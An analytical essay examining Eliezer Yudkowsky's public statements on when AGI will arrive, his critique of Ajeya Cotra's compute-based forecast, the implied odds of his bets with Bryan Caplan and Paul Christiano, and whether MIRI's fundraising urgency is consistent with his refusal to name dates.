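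The mathematical physicist John Baez asked Yudkowsky about timescales in a 2011 interview. Yudkowsky explained afterwards that he had "no logical way of knowing the answer" and was "reluctant to just make one up". He thought that timing an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was much harder than judging whether one would happen. A reader accused him of hypocrisy because he had once written a post against answering "I don't know". Another commenter replied that the post was about people who refuse to assign any probabilities. Spreading probability widely over many decades is a more precise way of saying "I don't know".

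Yudkowsky went further in refusing to give dates in his December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and wrote that he had not tried to produce a median year or translate his intuitions into probabilities. If that is true, he had no numerical forecast to hide. He did hold back his feelings about timing, which he worried "may be unwise to voice". Later in the essay he mentions an "unspoken median", by which he may have meant only the median that his behaviour implied, not a figure he was keeping secret.

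### The argument against dating AGI

The essay is an imaginary conversation with several forecasters. Its main target is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy, then MIRI's largest funder. Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the industrial revolution. She first estimated how large a neural network would need to be to match a human brain, how many examples it would need to learn from, and how much computation that would take. She then projected when that much computation would become affordable. Her median was about 2050, with a very wide spread on both sides.

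Yudkowsky's objection begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI for around 2010. Moravec used the retina to estimate that a brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second, then extrapolated the growth of computing power to find when a supercomputer would match it. By Yudkowsky's account, supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, almost exactly on schedule, but human-level AI did not follow.

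According to Yudkowsky, the date of AGI depends on three quantities:

1. How much computing power is available, which people can graph and extrapolate.
2. How much researchers know about building minds, which is much harder to graph.
3. How much computing power AGI would require at each level of knowledge, about which almost nothing is known.

AGI becomes possible when the available computing power meets the falling requirement. Moravec had a good graph of available computing power but none of the requirement, so he could not tell where the lines would cross. Yudkowsky compared relying on the one good graph to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. He thought computation was no better a basis for comparison, because AI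 would differ from a brain as much in how it uses computation as in how it uses electricity.

Yudkowsky didn't think error bars could fix the method. He imagined a law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if aliens confirmed the law, nobody could work out the date of the disaster without knowing the minimum IQ today. Carefully averaging ten estimates of that number would produce a respectable-looking date without adding any knowledge of when the disaster would happen.

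Cotra's model did allow for growing knowledge, by assuming that better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this assumption against the past. He thought it implied that researchers with the techniques of 2006, given about fifty times the computing power, could have matched any deep-learning result of 2021. He found that absurd, because the neural networks of 2006 stopped improving when people made them much deeper. His imaginary opponents in the dialogue reply that their model fits the past very well, but he prints a placeholder where their evidence should be, because he could not predict what they would say. The essay therefore doesn't answer the best defence of the report.

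One LessWrong commenter defended Cotra's framework as useful for practical decisions, such as whether to go to graduate school or which research project to begin, which depend on how likely AGI is within five years or twenty. If the biological comparisons are poor, the commenter argued, people can substitute their own estimates of the computation required and keep the rest of the model. Yudkowsky can consistently say that nobody has good numbers, but a donor deciding whether to give this year or in 2030 still has to rely on some estimate.

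Yudkowsky advised adopting a policy that doesn't require more than two years' warning. Two years before the first aeroplane and the first nuclear weapon, he wrote, people were still saying that such things were fifty years away. This is useful advice for a government designing an off switch, but less useful for someone choosing a degree, who may waste decades by following such a policy if AGI arrives in 2060.

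Yudkowsky also had personal reasons for silence. He feared that his stated probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions", and that he might give them weight anyway. He had found thinking about timelines bad for his mental health and worried that other people would cope less well. Some of the evidence for a date is also dangerous to discuss, and he wrote that he wouldn't draw attention to an AI technique if he thought it was promising, because he didn't want to make timelines shorter. That reason would justify withholding the argument for a forecast, but a median date alone would reveal very little about how to build AGI.

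### A median "well before 2050"

Yudkowsky admitted in the essay that a person can have a probability distribution over arrival dates without stating it. Someone who plans for some futures more than others is treating them as more likely or more important. He conceded that his own outward behaviour "seems to reveal a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050".

In his clearest public statement about the date of AGI, Yudkowsky gave it at least an even chance of arriving by some unspecified year well before 2050. One reader took this to mean 2045 at the latest and more probably 2040, but 2032 would also fit. Apart from objecting to the imaginary Open Philanthropy's method, he also told it that his own model implied its timelines were too long.

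Yudkowsky also rejected the argument that humility should move his forecast towards 2050, because being less confident doesn't by itself show whether a forecast should be earlier or later. A character called Humbali argues that a less confident person should spread probability over more years, which pushes the median later. A commenter argued similarly in the 2011 discussion that the more widely Yudkowsky spread his probability, the safer he should feel in the near future. Yudkowsky replied by imagining a forecast with a median 50,000 years away. If its probability is spread evenly enough, it gives about a 1% chance of AGI in the next thousand years, which nobody would call modest.

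### His statements in order

The table covers statements that include a date or imply one, along with two vaguer remarks from 2023 that readers often treat as forecasts.

| When | Event | Date | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Self-improving AI far surpasses humans | 2020 | "Most realistic estimate" |
| 1999 | War with nanotechnology | Before 2015 | Flat prediction |
| Around 1999 | The Singularity | 2005 | An aspiration |
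| 2011 or earlier | The Singularity | 2040 | Half his planning on each side, as a commenter recalled |
| December 2021 | AGI | Well before 2050 | Median implied by his behaviour |
| December 2021 | The world ends through AI trained by today's basic method | Before about 2040 | Probable, if that method is the cause |
| April 2022 | AGI | Earlier than the 2040s or 2050s | Criticism of a forecasting site |
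| December 2022 | A child conceived now reaches kindergarten | 2028 or 2029 | "May have a fair chance" |
| March 2023 | A young girl doesn't live to grow up | About 2035 | A fear |
| March 2023 | Young people's future is short | None | Probable |
| July 2023 | AI smarter than humanity | None | A "wild guess" about breakthroughs |

At 19, Yudkowsky predicted that AI would surpass humans by 2020. He also had a T-shirt spray-painted "Singularity 2005", the singularity being the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition. He later said he had wanted to build such an AI by then because people were dying for lack of it. Both 1999 forecasts in the table failed.

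Yudkowsky addressed these forecasts in the 2021 essay after Luke Muehlhauser read a draft and thought it should acknowledge them. He admitted that he was already a minor public intellectual when he made the errors. He defended the lack of probabilities by saying that hardly anyone in his circle used them in 1999. He wrote that the right answer then was "I don't know", but he thought his younger self had not been completely foolish, since for all anyone knew in 1999 a determined effort might have built AGI by 2005.

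Yudkowsky disliked the argument that because he had once failed to predict AGI, nobody can. But he also wrote that living through mistaken timelines had taught him how sincere and careful a wrong forecast can feel to the people making it. That seems a fair use of the experience. His failures are stronger evidence about his judgement at 19 than about whether anyone could do better.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the early predictions as part of a longer record. Its author originally meant to claim that a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. The author then decided this was too hard to defend, because the examples were the first that came to mind and probably a biased sample. The failed predictions are still a reason not to accept Yudkowsky's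 sense of timing on trust, but a few memorable errors don't show how often he is wrong.

The 2040 figure comes from the commenter who defended Yudkowsky in the discussion of the Baez interview, who recalled him saying "something like" this and put a question mark after the year. Even if Yudkowsky did divide his planning evenly between the two periods, he may not have thought them equally likely. A person may plan more for early AGI because there is more to do about it, or less because there is no time to do anything. If the commenter's memory is accurate, however, it suggests that Yudkowsky had a rough figure in mind when he declined to give Baez a timescale.

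Two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yudkowsky tried to calm people down with what he called "cold water" on the latest hype. He guessed that simply scaling up ChatGPT would not produce AGI, which would take "surprisingly long from here". He then wrote that parents conceiving that day "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". This was rather bleak reassurance, since it concerned whether a child would survive to about age five, and he hedged it with "may", "fair chance" and an earlier "I could be wrong".

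The passage in the *TIME* article that people cite for a date contains no forecast. In it, Yudkowsky described a private conversation about "the grief of seeing your daughter lose her first tooth" and thinking that she wouldn't get a chance to grow up. He used it to argue that the time for bargaining over a six-month pause had passed. A child who loses a first tooth at six will turn 18 about twelve years later, which gives 2035. But the sentence describes a fear, and a parent could feel that grief at a 20% chance of losing a child.

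He was similarly gloomy that month in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Asked for advice to young people, he told them not to expect a long life, because the future was "probably not that long at this point". In a TED talk published in July 2023, he said that nobody knew how to calculate when companies would build something smarter than humanity. He guessed that it would take "zero to two more breakthroughs" as large as the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. That guess can be turned into a date only if one knows how often such breakthroughs happen.

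Like the essay, the 2025 book presents timing as very hard to forecast and unnecessary for its conditional argument. The title of its anniversary post, "One Year Closer", suggests that an end is approaching but not how far away it is.

Yudkowsky stated his position most concisely in early 2025, in a comment on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a LessWrong post about having AI systems do alignment research. He imagined an honest AI telling Open Philanthropy in 2020 that "you have no idea when AI shows up but it's probably not that far". He declined to give a date but leaned towards an early one, and he seems to have held both positions since at least 2021.

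### How a commenter arrived at 2029

Yudkowsky's remark in that discussion was mainly an attack on what he called Open Philanthropy's "doctrine" of AGI in 2050. A commenter under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* responded by constructing a date for Yudkowsky from four of his public statements or actions:

| Evidence | Commenter's reading | What the event actually is |
|---|---|---|
| Essay of 2021 | Median well before 2050 | Arrival of AGI |
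| Kindergarten remark of 2022 | "Fair chance" in September 2028 or 2029 | A child's survival |
| *TIME* article of 2023 | Before about 2035 | A child's death before adulthood |
| Prediction-market trades | Up to 40% by 2030 | AI wipes out humanity |

The commenter concluded that Yudkowsky's median was 2029, "with very wide credible intervals around both sides", and asked whether he would call that "Yudkowsky's doctrine of AGI in 2029", copying the wording of Yudkowsky's description of Open Philanthropy's forecast. The commenter was evidently making a point about fairness, since a median with a wide spread is not a doctrine in either case. As an actual estimate, however, 2029 has several problems.

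The four pieces of evidence concern different events. Extinction could follow the arrival of AGI by weeks or by many years. Someone might expect AGI in 2029 and extinction in 2034, and a child could start school and learn to read in that time but die before adulthood. Without an estimate of the delay, remarks about a child's survival can't be averaged with a median date for AGI.

The figure of 2029 also seems to depend on reading "fair chance" as 50%. Kindergarten was about six years away when Yudkowsky wrote the remark. If extinction has the same chance of happening each year, different readings of the phrase imply these medians:

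| Child's chance of reaching kindergarten | Median year for extinction |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2026 |
| 50% | 2028 |
| 70% | 2034 |
| 80% | 2041 |

An English speaker might use "fair chance" for any of these probabilities, and "may" makes the phrase even less precise. The higher readings fit a remark about how surprisingly long AGI would take, while a gloomier reading fits the choice of such a low bar.

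The prediction-market figure conflicts with a median of 2029 for extinction. If Yudkowsky gives extinction a 40% chance by 2030, he thinks it will more likely happen later or never. To infer a median of 2029 for AGI from that figure, the commenter would need to assume that AGI could arrive well before the extinction it caused. Yudkowsky may believe that, but the evidence doesn't show it. A trade at 40% also doesn't necessarily reflect what the trader believes the probability to be.

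The *TIME* passage adds almost no evidence about when Yudkowsky expects AGI, because it contains no probability. It is compatible with a median estimate of 2029, but also with one of 2040 if the person making it finds even a slightly earlier date unbearable.

A reader can fairly infer that in 2021 Yudkowsky's median date for AGI was well before 2050, and that a year later he thought extinction within about six years was a serious possibility. These views are consistent with a median anywhere from the late 2020s to around 2040. One reader of the same remarks thought 2040 was the best reading of the essay, while another inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI capable of destroying humanity.

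A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a larger error, crediting Yudkowsky with a forecast of a 99.5% chance of extinction "well before 2050" unless governments stopped AI research. Yudkowsky had used "well before 2050" to describe a median estimate of when AGI would arrive. If, for example, he thought AGI had a 65% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 99.5% chance of killing everyone once it arrived, the chance of extinction by 2050 would be about 65%.

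### Criticising forecasts without publishing one

The sharpest complaint under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* came from Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. After saying that his friendship with Cotra biased him, he told Yudkowsky that he didn't think Yudkowsky had "ever made concrete predictions publicly", and that this made it worse behaviour to criticise people who had.

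Shlegeris also thought that Yudkowsky was exaggerating Cotra's error. She had given AGI about a 15% chance before 2036, with perhaps 10 percentage points of that between 2025 and 2036. He guessed that some people with shorter timelines might have given those years 40%. If AGI arrives in that period, they will have assigned it four times as much probability as she did, an advantage of two bits (one for each doubling), which is real but not overwhelming. Some of them had also expected AGI before 2025 and had already lost points for that.

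The first part of the charge is too strong. Yudkowsky had published a median "well before 2050" in 2021 and had told Open Philanthropy that its timelines were too long. Both are checkable predictions about direction, and the evidence so far has supported them. By early 2025, Cotra's own median had moved to about 2031 or 2032, although for a substantially weaker milestone than the one in her report.

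But Yudkowsky's predictions are much harder to score than Cotra's. Her report gives a probability for every year, so a reader can calculate how well she did whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2070. Yudkowsky could claim success whether it arrives in 2030 or 2044, while the people he criticises can score badly in either case.

Yudkowsky's best reply, in the essay, is that a critic can show that someone else's method can't produce a date without offering a better date. Moravec's critics in 1988 needed only to point out that he had no evidence that a computer as fast as a brain would be as intelligent as one. They didn't have to offer 2035 in place of 2010. Yudkowsky made the same argument in a later exchange, writing that admitting ignorance is better than "a bunch of wrong stuff". He summarised his reply to Cotra as a statement that neither of them knew, followed by a direction of error that he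 gave only because people insisted on one.

This is a good answer to the demand for a rival forecast, because if Cotra's method was invalid in 2020, it was invalid whatever Yudkowsky privately expected. The same answer is a weaker defence of his later claim that a median of 2050 looks "nuts in retrospect". That claim judges her forecast by its results, which requires comparing it with what other people predicted. Suppose that his own median in 2021 was 2040, a year by which Cotra's model gave roughly a 25% chance of AGI. He beats her by one bit if AGI arrives by 2040, and she beats him by a little over half a bit if it doesn't, but neither margin is large enough to show that the other's forecast was foolish.

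Yudkowsky (2025) argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy and much of the effective altruism movement had bad timelines, reached by invalid reasoning, and that these beliefs controlled funding. He asked readers to refute the claim before he published a longer critique. If he is right, a mistaken median forecast cost the field money in years when it might have mattered. Showing that would require knowing what funders would have done with a better forecast. A funder who had accepted "I don't know" would still have needed to choose a budget.

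One critic thought Yudkowsky had also been much harder on late forecasts than on early ones. The critic noted that well-known people had predicted AGI by 2027, and knew of no public pushback from Yudkowsky except the kindergarten remark, which itself implied a short timeline. The critic argued that if AI able to destroy humanity arrives after 2037, Cotra's explicit forecast will have been more accurate than Yudkowsky's implied one.

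Yudkowsky answered that he had been telling people for years to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs". He had disliked the title of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, because he thought it sacrificed credibility for short-term attention. He had said nothing at the time because he didn't expect an objection to have any effect. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected before publication. Yudkowsky wrote, "Noted as a possible error on my part".

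## What Yudkowsky's public bets imply

Although Yudkowsky dislikes giving dates for AGI, he has bet on what AI will do by particular years. In 2017 he made a bet with an economist on human extinction, and in 2022 another alignment researcher published the terms of a bet with him on a mathematics contest. He also reportedly traded on extinction in a prediction market. All three involve numbers, which his essays and interviews mostly lack, but inferring his beliefs from those numbers takes some work.

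### Betting on the end of the world

In an ordinary bet, the loser pays after the result. This doesn't work for a bet on extinction, because if the pessimist is right, nobody is left to pay or to spend the winnings. The economist Bryan Caplan gets around this by paying his opponent in advance. As he put it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, "The optimist prepays the pessimist", who can spend the money before the end and pays back a larger sum if the end doesn't come.

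A bet on human extinction is a loan from the optimist to the pessimist, who repays it only if the world survives. Fair terms therefore depend on interest rates as well as on the chance of extinction. The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to repay many years later.

### The bet with Caplan

In January 2017, Caplan announced that he had just sent Yudkowsky $100. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan 2017) gives the full terms, which Yudkowsky wrote. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned AI" ends the world before 1 January 2030.

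Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth when the bet ends, whatever AI has done. He also wins if someone who controls an AGI deliberately uses it to end the world in a specific way, but not if the world ends because someone built an AGI and simply released it. If either man dies, his heirs inherit the debt or the claim.

Yudkowsky gave his reason for betting in the terms, which required Caplan to mention in his announcement that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was "trying to exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning abilities to this end". Caplan had a perfect record in public bets, and if he kept it, humanity would still be alive in 2030. This reason is presumably at least half a joke, since Caplan won his earlier bets by choosing them well, and choosing this one can't change what AI does. But it means that Yudkowsky wanted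 to lose and didn't offer the terms as his estimate of the odds.

Caplan thought he had mainly bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, because at that rate he could have turned $100 into $200 after inflation without Yudkowsky's help. He considered such high rates very unlikely, but still vastly more likely than doomsday.

### The probability of extinction that the terms imply

Let *p* be the probability that Yudkowsky never has to repay, and *r* the yearly return, after inflation, that he could get on money elsewhere. The bet is fair to him if $100 in 2017 is worth the same as the repayment he expects to make 13 years later:

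100 = (1 − *p*) × 200 / (1 + *r*)^13

Rearranged, this gives *p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2. The table shows the result for several rates.

| Yearly return after inflation | $100 grows by 2030 to | Implied probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | About $200 | 0% |

Someone could make the same bet whether they thought extinction by 2030 was as likely as not or impossible. A cautious saver might use the 2% row. Someone who would otherwise have bought shares and expected 5% a year would need to put the chance of extinction at only 6% to accept the bet. A person paying 15% interest on a credit card should accept Caplan's $100 even if certain that the world will survive, because the bet is a cheaper loan. One reader guessed that Caplan was having fun and that Yudkowsky knew he would at worst have received a long-term loan on fairly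 good terms.

Under the formula, a dollar in 2030 is also worth the same to Yudkowsky as a dollar in 2017, apart from interest. If he expected to be richer by 2030, repayment would hurt less, and he could reasonably accept the bet at a lower probability. He may not have thought very hard about any of this, since only $100 was at stake.

Whichever rate is right, the figure is a minimum, because someone who accepts a bet that is fair at 35% might put the probability at 35% or 95%. There is slight evidence that Yudkowsky's own estimate wasn't near the top of that range. According to one forum commenter, Caplan said that these were the best odds he could get. A pessimist who was 90% sure of extinction, and ignored interest, could have promised to repay up to $1,000 without expecting to lose money. But people haggle even over terms they would accept.

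The probability also includes human extinction from causes other than AI. If a pandemic killed everyone in 2028, Yudkowsky would owe the money under the terms but never pay it. Caplan noticed this and wrote that he would happily have bet at the same odds on the end of the world from any cause.

The bet is even weaker evidence about AGI. AGI could arrive in 2027 and take control of every government, and Caplan would still win if some people were alive on New Year's Day 2030. Yudkowsky also made the bet in January 2017, almost six years before ChatGPT, and has had no way to adjust his stake as his views changed.

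Caplan later remarked that although Yudkowsky had "legions of disciples", nobody else had tried to make the same bet until Greg Colburn accepted one. Yudkowsky's followers could decline the bet and still believe what they say. Assuming a 2% real return, even someone with the extremely alarming belief that extinction by 2030 has a 20% chance would lose money on average at the terms Yudkowsky accepted. Refusing those terms shows only that a person puts the probability below about a third or doesn't think $100 is worth the trouble.

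### The Olympiad bet with Christiano

Yudkowsky's second bet grew out of a long argument with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, about whether AI would progress gradually or in sudden jumps. Christiano expected more gradual progress. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published parts of the argument as transcripts. In November 2021 the two men looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians with six problems worth seven points each. About 8% of contestants win gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its 2025 result.

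Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the forecasts in February 2022:

| Event at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest wins gold | Under 8% | Over 16% |
| An AI built before the contest solves the hardest problem | Under 4% | No forecast |

The AI had to follow the time limits and similar rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal for testing AI at the Olympiad. Yudkowsky objected to its rule that the system be open-source before the contest began, and stood by his 16% estimate that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025. A silver or bronze medal would earn him nothing, since Christiano thought those results much more likely, at perhaps 20%.

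Yudkowsky seems to have reached his number quickly. After someone in the discussion mentioned that Metaculus put the chance of the challenge being met by 2025 at about 8%, he said his own probability was at least 16%, double that. He added that he would have to think more before saying how much higher it was. Christiano invited him to raise it before the bet became final, and later treated it as exactly 16%.

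The stake was credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16%, and Christiano put it at 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% against Yudkowsky's 84%, a ratio of 1.1. The payoff was lopsided because both men expected no gold medal. By his own estimate, Yudkowsky was more than five times as likely to lose as to win.

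### What happened in July 2025

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the minimum for a gold medal. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that each solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Olympiad coordinators officially graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its own. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results without knowing how much time and help a company had allowed its model, and how much it had selected among answers. He declined to comment on self-reported scores whose methods had not been disclosed in advance.

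Many people were surprised. Traders on prediction markets had thought a gold that year unlikely, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. On Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* required either Yudkowsky or Christiano to acknowledge the result. It had been unclear whether an AI built after the contest could count, because, as Christiano explained on Manifold, he and Yudkowsky had used different wording at different times. Christiano settled on systems built before the 2025 contest. The market later resolved to yes, and a commenter under Christiano's original post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result, which meant Yudkowsky had won.

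*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* says the outcome of the bet was not "super clear cut", because Christiano had most doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and in 2025 none did. That seems generous to Christiano, since the bet was about gold. He was right about the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it, so Christiano earned no credit against him there.

### What one bit is worth

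If a reader began by giving Yudkowsky's and Christiano's judgement about AI equal weight, one bit, taken literally, would move the weights to two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano suggested this as a rule, then withdrew it after a commenter objected that it was far too strong. The commenter would have used a ratio of about 1.05 to one, which raises Yudkowsky's share from 50% to 51%. Each man had spent at most a few hours on the question, and Christiano had never worked in the field, so a wrong guess there is a poor reason to distrust his views on everything else.

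Other people did better than Yudkowsky. One commenter under the 2022 post gave 30% and, when asked why, said it was just an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. That forecast beat Yudkowsky's by 0.9 bits, almost as much as Yudkowsky's beat Christiano's. Another commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given more than 16%. Christiano had been uneasy about this from the start, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view.

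Luck in the choice of problems mattered too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50. The Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but that year it had only one. Epoch AI argued that earlier systems could solve problems about as hard as those five, so the medals mostly showed greater reliability. Christiano had foreseen something like this in 2022, when he wrote that with four contests to try, one would probably be fairly easy for machines, and that this possibility accounted for most of his probability of a gold.

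*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, by contrast, treats the method as more important than the medal. OpenAI reported that it had used a general language model without tools and had done very little work specific to the Olympiad. If so, the result is stronger evidence about AI in general than one from a purpose-built theorem prover would have been. But it doesn't obviously favour Yudkowsky's side of the original argument. Google's earlier, more specialised system had scored 28 points in 2024, with more time than contestants get, and a rise from 28 to 35 in a year looks fairly gradual. One commenter under the bet admitted to having lost track of which theories had led to the disagreement.

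Apart from how much credit Yudkowsky deserves, the medal is evidence about when powerful AI might arrive. Christiano had written in advance that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That doubles the odds, from one to three up to two to three, which is also one bit of evidence. But 40% by 2040 still puts the median after 2040, and anyone can make this update without trusting Yudkowsky more. Yudkowsky's 16% was a forecast about school mathematics, and people who expected AGI in 2030 or in 2060 could equally have given it.

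In early 2025, months before the contest, a commenter cited the bet in reply to Shlegeris's complaint that Yudkowsky had made no concrete predictions. The bet is a fair counterexample to the claim that he had made none. Someone replied that the bet was with Christiano rather than Cotra, whose forecast Yudkowsky had been attacking, and that a win would give Yudkowsky only one bit of evidence in his favor.

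### Trading on extinction with play money

The commenter who estimated Yudkowsky's median as 2029 also claimed that he bet on Manifold at up to 40% that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030. The comment doesn't include the dates or sizes of the trades, so the 40% figure is best treated as the commenter's report.

Even if the report is accurate, he gives up very little by making these trades. The markets use mana, a play money that "can't be cashed out", according to Manifold. A share that pays 100 mana if humanity dies out also pays only when its owner is dead. Someone who buys one at 40 mana spends a few points on a website to make a public statement. The buyer might also hope to sell it at 50 to a more frightened trader next year, which would be a bet on the mood of other traders.

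People who bet on survival have weak incentives too. Manifold's market on human extinction before 2030 was at about 14% with roughly seven years to go. A trader who was certain of survival could pay 86 mana for a share worth 100 in 2030, a return of about 2.2% a year, and could do better on almost any other question. Traders therefore have little reason to correct a price that is too high. One trader noticed that extinction from any cause was priced lower than extinction caused by AI, which is inconsistent if both markets cover the same period, because extinction from any cause includes extinction caused by AI.

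*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* compared prices like these to opinion polls for the same reasons. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called them "mana-weighted polls", because traders with more mana have more influence on the price. Kendiukhov also created markets that avoid part of the problem, such as one on whether Yudkowsky will ever claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year of the claim. Traders who bet that he will can collect before that year is up.

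Yudkowsky's 40% and the 35% that the Caplan bet implies at a 2% return do not confirm each other. The 35% comes from choosing one row of a table, and the 40% comes from a trade in which nobody could lose money.

### Why there aren't more bets

*Betting on AI risk* takes up the economist Tyler Cowen's question of why people who expect AI to end the world don't invest accordingly. It mentions two common replies, citing Yudkowsky among others. Some people say they did, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and got rich. Others say that markets will never price in such an unprecedented event. Neither reply helps an outsider much in estimating the probability of extinction. Buying Nvidia is a bet that AI will be profitable, which plenty of people believe without expecting AI to kill them. And a trader who bets on share prices falling can profit only if they fall before everyone dies.

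Yudkowsky did name other forecasts he was willing to disagree with Christiano about. In a comment under the Olympiad post, he listed three events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view of the world than on his own:

- Ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year.
- The world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends.
- Someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model.

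Christiano didn't expect the first, and thought the third would come only after humanity had already faced the danger from misaligned AI. He was happy to bet on the second, but the terms were awkward because Yudkowsky expected AI to overtake humanity before the economy had time to double. Christiano suggested, for example, paying Yudkowsky if growth jumped from under 10% one year to 50% the next. He found it unsatisfying that the bet would pay out only just before the end of the world, and noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

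They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could risk his reputation on a surprising forecast. Christiano reported that they couldn't find a clear disagreement of that kind "that would resolve before the end of days".

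## Whether the appeals, the refusals and the bets are consistent

MIRI asked strangers to give soon, while its co-founder declined to date AGI and made bets that fit many dates. A critic could turn this into a charge against the institute, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The appeals ask for money now because time is short.
2. That reason depends on when AGI will arrive.
3. MIRI's best-known thinker won't give his forecast.
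4. So MIRI asks donors to act on a belief they can't check.

The appeals, the refusals and the bets don't contradict each other. MIRI can honestly ask for money without knowing when AGI will arrive, just as an engineer can ask for money to repair a bridge without knowing when it will fall. The complaint that MIRI wants donors to take the urgency on trust is fairer in some years than in others.

### Which premises hold in which years

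| Appeal | Short time as a reason to give | Depends on when AGI arrives | Forecast that donors could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Short time to influence a young field | Slightly | Human-equivalent AI likely within a century |
| 2016 | No | – | About 50% by 2048, in the FAQ |
| 2017 | Long delays in making AGI safe | Partly | "Medium-to-high probability" of no AGI by 2035 |
| 2018 | Only in the update four days earlier | Partly | The same phrase, 19 months old |
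| 2019 | No | – | The same phrase, over two and a half years old |
| 2025 | "The next few years" | Probably | Staff median of nine years, from a 2023 poll |

The first premise is plainly true only of 2025. Soares wrote in 2015 that time was of the essence, but he meant the few years in which a new field's habits would form. The second premise is never wholly true, but it is nearly true in 2025, when MIRI gave no reason unrelated to AGI for the political window to close.

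The critic is right, in the third premise, that Yudkowsky doesn't publish a probability for each date, but Yudkowsky has said more than the critic allows. In March 2016 he said that, if forced at gunpoint to infer a forecast from his own behaviour, he would answer that he seemed to be planning for AGI in 8 to 40 years, or between 2024 and 2056. He chose those limits partly because he could do very little in under eight years and would have to plan again after forty anyway. The range is therefore not quite a forecast, but it shows that he wasn't acting as if AGI would arrive by 2020.

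Soares was more forthcoming, and in 2021 put the odds of AGI by 2070 at around 85%, a figure that appears at the start of the transcript *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. One of his reasons was that AI seemed to have come further since 1970 than it still had to go. A commenter under *Against AGI Timelines* argues that people can reasonably state a probability distribution even with very little evidence, because there is no default forecast that they would need special confidence to depart from. Yudkowsky worried that his numbers would be worse than his intuitions, which is a reason not to rely on them heavily, but he could publish them with that warning.

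In the conclusion, "check" could mean finding out whether a forecast was right or finding out what MIRI believed. Donors in 2017 had no way to find out whether a forecast for 2035 was right, whoever made it. They could reasonably want to know what MIRI believed, and on that meaning the charge is strongest for 2018, when Soares called for haste and the only recent estimate was a vague phrase. The conclusion doesn't follow from Yudkowsky's silence in 2025, because MIRI had published the median from a poll of its researchers, although the poll was two years old by then.

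### Acting early without a date

The best defence of MIRI is that a person can be very unsure when AGI will arrive and still have a strong reason to start alignment research now. Suppose that the research takes 20 years and that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 80 years, so the median is 40 years away. Research that starts now has a 75% chance of finishing in time, and each year of delay lowers that chance by 1.25 percentage points. If finishing in time would save eight billion people and failing to finish would save no one, each year of delay would lose 100 million lives on average. Spreading the same probability over 160 years would halve that loss to 50 million, but few people would change their minds about starting now because of that.

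A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity in 2019, explained the idea with a cooking analogy. Coffee that is due in 15 minutes and takes 10 to brew can wait a little, but if bread is due in an hour, someone may need to start heating the oven immediately.

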